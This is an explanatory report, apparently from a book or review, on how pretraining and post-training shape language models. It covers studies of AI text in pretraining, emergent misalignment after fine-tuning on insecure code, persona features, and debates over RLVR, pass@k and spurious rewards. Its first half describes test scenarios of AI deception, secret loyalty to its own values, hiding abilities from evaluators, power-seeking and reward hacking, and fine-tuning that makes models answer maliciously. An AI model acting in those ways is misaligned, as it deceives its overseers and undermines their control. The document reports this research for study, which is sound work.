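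A multiple-choice prompt can specify which character a pretrained model should answer as. Tice and colleagues began their prompts with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", described a situation with two possible actions, and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter. They used four layouts and both orders of the options, because small changes in layout can alter a pretrained model's answers. They also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of pretraining to train the models on the format.

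With two options, a model that ignores the content picks the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of the questions at random, and chooses the misaligned action in a quarter of the rest. Its misalignment rate is

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45

A second model that interprets every question correctly and chooses the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time gets the same score, although it would be far more dangerous. A rate near 50 per cent may therefore reflect poor comprehension more than misalignment.

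### How text about AI changes the pretrained model

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about dangerous AI makes models behave dangerously. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had filtered most documents that discussed AI, about 9 per cent of the total. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

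The test had 4,174 questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Other questions concern deception, hiding abilities from evaluators and seeking power.

On the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 51 per cent for the model that saw examples of badly behaved AI, 31 per cent for the model whose training text had such examples filtered out, and 9 per cent for the model that saw examples of well-behaved AI, so good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

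The synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions, so a model could have scored well by remembering the documents. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the examples of good behaviour still reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while the examples of bad behaviour made no difference. The effect evidently extended to new questions about similar risks, but not necessarily to every aspect of character. Fiction about virtuous AI helped much less than the targeted documents, and the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on a questionnaire about traits such as manipulativeness. The researchers attribute that result to the filtered model's poor grasp of how an AI system behaves, which pushed its answers towards chance.

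### The same models after further training

All the models then went through the same further training, first fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The plain prompt is "You are an AI assistant." The values prompt adds the words "helpful, honest, and harmless". "At the end" means the model was trained on the synthetic documents only in a short extra stage after the rest of pretraining.

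| Text about AI in pretraining | Pretrained | Trained, plain prompt | Trained, values prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

With the plain prompt, which is the closest match to the one the pretrained models received, further training cut misaligned choices by 3.7 percentage points for the model trained on ordinary text and by 24.0 points for the model that saw bad examples throughout. It raised them by 13.5 points for the model that saw good examples at the end. An evaluator who judged the training by its gain over the pretrained model would therefore call the same procedure nearly useless, very effective or harmful, depending on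 the model. Yet after further training, the model that saw good examples still made far fewer misaligned choices than the one that saw bad examples.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the rises occurred because the safety examples in the further training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking. They say the large fall in the third row may have occurred because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. They have no clear explanation for why the timing of the documents matters so much.

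These results come from one training run for each kind of text, using small models and simple choices between two options. The further training did not include reinforcement learning or training in long reasoning, which developers of leading models now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and another in which they tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

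When Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 700 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice exercises, the misalignment rates generally stayed the same. Earlier work on the "elasticity" of alignment had predicted that they would drift back towards the pretrained rates.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes building the intended character into pretraining from the first token. Its method adds first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10 per cent of the documents. Later training attaches this character to the assistant. If the method works, the pretrained model would no longer be a neutral baseline for measuring alignment training, because part of that training would already have happened.

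### A narrow step that made a trained model worse

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked out as interesting, compared with 6 per cent on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

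Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and also fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code as a control. Higher percentages are better in every row.

| Test | GPT-4o before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentences | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |

On the eight selected questions, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for models trained on secure code.

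The size of the harm depends on which model is the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored 12.0 points worse than the original GPT-4o but 19.5 points worse than the control, because fine-tuning on secure code improved the score. On MACHIAVELLI, it scored 17.7 points worse than the original and 13.9 points worse than the control. A company deciding whether to use the fine-tuned model needs the comparison with the original. The comparison with the control separates the effect of the flaws in the code from the effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

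Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found a consistent difference between training on secure and insecure code in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Training on bad medical advice, which is closer in content to the test, worsened all 12 models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning of four models on three subjects.

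Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without showing the model any bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became more broadly misaligned as training progressed. Its only feedback was a single number for each answer, which suggests that the training drew on a pattern the model had already learned.

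### Whether such a model returns to its pretrained behaviour

One explanation is that narrow training erodes the assistant's safety training, so the model behaves more like its pretrained version. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the trained assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a fixed answer in which the AI wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The assistant assigned a low probability to the later, more violent words. The pretrained and insecure-code versions assigned similar, much higher probabilities to the answer.

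This is evidence that both versions tolerate such text, but it doesn't measure how often either would write it. Both also spread their probability over a wider range of next words than the assistant did, which makes many unusual continuations more likely, harmful or not.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on several kinds of narrow data, some of it harmful, and compared their harmlessness scores with the pretrained model's, question by question. A judge model rated 50 or 100 answers to each question. All seven fine-tuned models scored differently from the pretrained model on 320 questions about harmful subjects, as did three of five on 1,414 everyday questions. The average correlation between the fine-tuned and pretrained scores was about 0.30 on both sets, which accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between questions. The fine-tuned models kept some of the pretrained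 model's pattern of scores but had not simply reverted to it.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice. Because the model had no safety training, the loss of such training cannot explain the change. But it had been trained as an assistant, so the result doesn't rule out the loss of other learned habits.

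Pretrained models can become less aligned too. In two runs with the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment scores were 1.34 and 2.29 points lower on their ten-point scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Only the second difference was statistically significant. The differences for the assistant version were 3.06 and 4.42 points, so assistant training may have added to the effect but apparently wasn't necessary for it.

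Bayesian updating suggests how a model could become less safe than its pretrained starting point. Suppose 2 per cent of the characters a pretrained model might continue are malicious, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely as any other to supply insecure code without a warning. After one such answer, the odds that the character is malicious rise from 2:98 to 100:98, a probability of about 51 per cent. A model that had only returned to its prior would continue a malicious character 2 per cent of the time.

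Wang and colleagues found evidence for this kind of selection inside GPT-4o. They looked for directions in the model's internal activations that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They called one the "toxic persona", and it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

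Better pretraining has not so far protected models from harmful fine-tuning, though it might be expected to help if such fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became misaligned, including the one trained on depictions of well-behaved AI throughout pretraining. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure when researchers gave an already trained Llama model about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

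Repairing the damage appears easier, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a misaligned GPT-4o trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only 0.1 per cent of the time, yet still gave some when a prompt resembled the original coding data. An evaluator who compared it with the original GPT-4o only on ordinary questions would find no difference.

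### Comparisons that developers could publish

None of these experiments compares a leading assistant of 2026 with the pretrained model behind it. The natural place for that comparison is a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Developers can more easily compare a new release with the previous one, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployment. Users can learn from this whether the new release is safer, but not how much of its behaviour came from pretraining.

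To find out how further training changes a model's safety, a developer would have to test the pretrained model, a snapshot from each later stage and the finished assistant on the same tasks. The developer would also need to report the exact prompts, the character those prompts imply and the score that random answers would get. For long tasks with software tools, even this may not be enough, because a pretrained model could do no harm simply because it failed to operate the tools.

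Intermediate snapshots matter because a large improvement at one stage can hide damage at the next. Suppose a pretrained model makes a harmful choice in 30 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning on good examples cuts this to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 3 per cent. The final rate is a tenth of the pretrained model's, so comparing only those two models would miss that reinforcement learning tripled the rate of harm.

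## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model's reasoning

A pretrained model can also be the baseline for measuring ability. To build a reasoning model, developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. For mathematics, the program compares the answer with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. When each model gets one try per problem, the trained model usually beats the pretrained model by a wide margin. The pretrained model can catch up when it gets hundreds of tries, and researchers disagree about what this means. Training may have made correct answers more frequent without making any new problem solvable.

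### Counting success over many tries

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k for that problem is 1 - (1-p)^k.

Evaluators don't know p. They could draw k answers and see whether any is correct, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. They therefore draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

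pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 - 56/252 = 0.78. This estimator is unbiased because every group is a fair sample of k tries. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for p in 1 - (1-p)^k would give 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average.

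In an invented example, a trained model can solve 60 per cent of problems, each with probability 0.9 per try, and never solves the rest. The pretrained model it started from can solve 90 per cent of problems, but each with probability only 0.1 per try.

| Tries | Trained model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

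The trained model is six times as likely as the pretrained model to succeed when each gets one try, but the pretrained model overtakes it when each gets eleven. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer, whereas best-of-n must use a proxy reward to choose one.

### Where the curves cross

The dispute centres on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong school students. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason.

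Each model had up to 128 tries per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small, hard ones. The models trained with reinforcement learning led when given few tries, but the pretrained models they started from typically caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

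The models also solved mostly the same problems. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR brings out reasoning the starting model already has and does not go beyond it. In contrast, they found that distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers, raised the pass@k curve well above the pretrained model's.

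Their own results vary more than this conclusion suggests. In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on similar problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Similar problems, 1 try | Similar problems, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
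| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the pretrained one on MATH500 with 256 tries per problem, as were models trained with five other algorithms. The trained model fell clearly behind later, when it had practised on the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

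GRPO, the algorithm used to train most of these models, may partly explain the losses. It samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 92 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Updates from other problems can meanwhile make the rare correct approach even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses should fall mainly on problems the model rarely solves, because training can commit to a wrong approach before sampling the right one.

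Reduced variety explains only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the pretrained model's, but it still solved fewer problems when both models had many tries. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at one problem have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. A high score with that many tries may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

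In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The pretrained model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of tries up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the pretrained model's training data ends.

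Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers use correct reasoning and reach the right result 90 per cent of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 20 per cent of the time. If a right result earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.41. On average, correctly reasoned answers score 0.49 above this and flawed ones 0.21 below it, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. They acknowledge that the argument fails for any problem where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often than correct reasoning.

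Lucky guesses can't account for the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues also found it in coding, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The pretrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school word problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model had one for four of six.

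The stricter measure is also imperfect because it relies on a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. If that model struggled to follow the pretrained model's less orderly answers, the same gap would appear. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each answer several times and checking some of the hardest cases by hand. But the trained model showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva. These results suggest that guessing inflates pass@k on some hard mathematics tests, particularly those with short numerical answers.

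### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. ProRL, a 2025 method from Nvidia, trains for much longer and periodically replaces the reference policy in its KL penalty with a newer version of the model. Its developers claimed that this expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the claim in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the starting model and the trained one between 1,024 and 16,384 tries on most of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

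Chance alone can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses. A model tested twice will solve some hard questions only once, but this would produce about as many gains as losses. All eight trained models examined had more losses than gains overall.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. An earlier ProRL model solved 96 per cent of hard graph-colouring puzzles with one try, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28 per cent with one try and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 tries the starting model was ahead, at 40 per cent to 30.

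ProRL started from a model that its developers had already fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, rather than from a raw pretrained model. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever that fine-tuning added, and the starting model may already have been able to solve many of the questions that RLVR might otherwise have made solvable.

Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same pretrained model and the same problems. With 256 tries per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the pretrained model on all six benchmarks, while the RLVR model solved more on two and fewer on four. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher with one try (40.8 against 36.0 per cent) but lower with 256 (55.2 against 66.9 per cent). Further training therefore does not inevitably reduce coverage.

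Reinforcement learning seems to produce gains and losses at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 tries, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. Updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's on both difficult benchmarks, while updates on problems it often solved could lower pass@256. A drop in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing.

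Two smaller experiments show that researchers can interpret such figures very differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model answered correctly only after RLVR, and found that the pretrained model solved each one within 64 tries. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training. Its score with 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They treat the high starting score as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the rise could equally count as a small expansion, and it contrasts with the decline that Yue and colleagues described.

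### Combining skills

Training might also extend what a model can solve by making it more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the whole problem 12 per cent of the time. The pretrained model could already produce every step, but it would not have produced the full solution in any realistic number of tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for how RLVR produces abilities that look new.

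Experiments support a limited version of this idea. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RLVR, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had seen in training, and problems whose structure was new to it. It still had trouble with some deeply nested calculations.

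*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Compared with RLVR on single problems, training on these pairs raised average accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. These are averages over single answers, so they don't show that the pretrained models could never have solved the chains.

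Other tests found that skills do not combine so easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately, often scoring more than 69 per cent on each, but nearly always failed at problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR extended a model's ability from chained problems with two parts to ones with three to five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

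*Select and Improve* notes that its result conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RLVR taught models to combine skills they already had. Together, the results suggest that a model must occasionally attempt the right kind of combination before RLVR can strengthen it. Whether it makes such attempts depends as much on pretraining and fine-tuning as on reinforcement learning.

### Sampling the pretrained model more carefully

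Pass@k gives the pretrained model many tries and a perfect checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how well the model could do with a single final answer and no checker. Their method samples from a "power distribution", formed by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power (4 in their main experiments) and rescaling the results to sum to one. This makes answers that were already likely much more likely.

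Developers often lower the sampling temperature for a similar effect, but this sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for what can follow it. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.40, while another leads to three solutions with probability 0.20 each. Squaring the openings' probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60, and renormalising gives the first opening a 31 per cent chance. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions instead gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the first has a 57 per cent chance. The power distribution can therefore give more weight to an opening with one likely continuation than to one with several less likely ones.

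Exact sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model generates part of an answer, then regenerates everything after a randomly chosen position. The algorithm accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions, and the process repeats. On MATH500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

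The table compares the results with those of GRPO, in per cent. HumanEval is a programming test, whereas the RLVR training used only mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
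| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

In the first row, power sampling recovers 87 per cent of the gain from RLVR, and low temperature alone recovers 67 per cent. RLVR therefore adds 28.9 points over the pretrained model under ordinary sampling, but only 9.5 points over the same model at low temperature. The Phi results are less informative because RLVR barely improved that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming, so the RLVR-trained version was easy to outperform.

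Power sampling helps much less on harder problems, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 120 AIME problems and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. When every method had the same limit on answer length, power sampling was no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. It also produced more answers that repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion.

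In one experiment, the pretrained model wrote the answers, and the trained model's choice replaced a token only where the two models preferred different tokens. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens.

| Method | AIME problems solved with one try |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.0% |
| Pretrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the pretrained model's own top choice where the two models differ | 14.7% |
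| Trained model's choice where the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A single opening word recovers about a third of the gain from RLVR, so part of what the training added was a good way to begin an answer. Most of the rest came from later choices that the pretrained model would not usually make. An average answer contained about 250 tokens borrowed from the RLVR-trained model. The pretrained model would be very unlikely to make all those choices by chance, although it might not need every one to solve the problem.

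With 256 tries, the mixed method also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5 against 61.4 per cent). Those better choices therefore do not require the loss of coverage that occurs in training. However, the method needs the trained model and runs both models at every token, so it can be used to study the gain but not to avoid training.

### Training on random rewards

If training mainly brings out what the pretrained model can already do, the rewards may not have to be correct. Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If the baseline is the model trained on random rewards instead of the pretrained model, the gain from correct rewards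 falls to 7.7 points.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.90 is effectively uncapped because its limit of 1.08 exceeds the maximum probability of 1. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare tokens. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output it already favoured. For Qwen2.5-Math, these include reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematical problems.

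Contaminated test data is a rival explanation, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the official Qwen2.5-Math report acknowledges possible contamination.

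A third group of researchers argues that clipping bias is too small to explain the gains and that stronger models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit more. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

Contamination would also affect the wider dispute. A partly memorised solution may appear once in several hundred tries, raising the pretrained model's pass@k without any reasoning. It may also be among the model's most likely complete answers, which power sampling favours. Much of the evidence for the crossover and for power sampling comes from Qwen2.5 models and older tests, although Yue and colleagues found the crossover with Llama too.

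Random rewards are also not a neutral baseline, because their effect depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem before the tokens greatly changed the model's final accuracy. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models showed the same pattern. The instruction presumably draws out mathematical habits that random updates can reinforce. A random-reward control therefore removes information about correctness but keeps the prompt's effects.

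### In the distribution, or available at a usable cost

As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible token some probability, so every correct solution of permitted length has a chance above zero. If that is enough to place a solution in the pretrained model's distribution, RLVR could never add anything, and neither could distillation. Evaluators often discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some solutions impossible, but that limit comes from the sampling settings rather than the model.

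Asking whether a pretrained model can already solve a problem is more useful with a minimum success rate, such as one in 1,000 tries. Even then, a finite test can't rule out a low success rate, just as it can't rule out rare harmful behaviour. If the model fails all 1,024 tries, those results are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries would usually look unsolvable in such a test, so training that made it succeed every time would seem to add a new ability. But the trained model could be as little as 9.2 nats from the pretrained one on that problem.

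The experiments don't establish a general ceiling, because they used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs. By 2026, leading systems could solve research mathematics far harder than the AIME, so the limits found in these small models don't apply to all further training. But those systems also started from much stronger pretrained models. Without pass@k results for those pretrained models, we can't infer from the systems' success how much reinforcement learning contributed.

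Whether repeated sampling is practical depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs might accept a success rate of one in 10,000, which gives an even chance of a correct proof after about 7,000 tries. Someone who needs advice and can't check it would be unable to pick out the correct answer from the other 9,999. Power sampling doesn't need a checker, but it requires extra computation for every question, whereas training is done once. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy, which reduces this disadvantage on the kinds of problem where power sampling works.

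The difference in reliability is much larger on tasks with many steps. If the water agent has to make ten correct decisions, a success rate of 0.9 per decision gives it a 35 per cent chance, while a rate of 0.1 gives it one chance in 10 billion. It can't start again if a wrong decision floods a street. Training that only raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore have made the task possible for the city, even though the pretrained model could already make each decision correctly some of the time.
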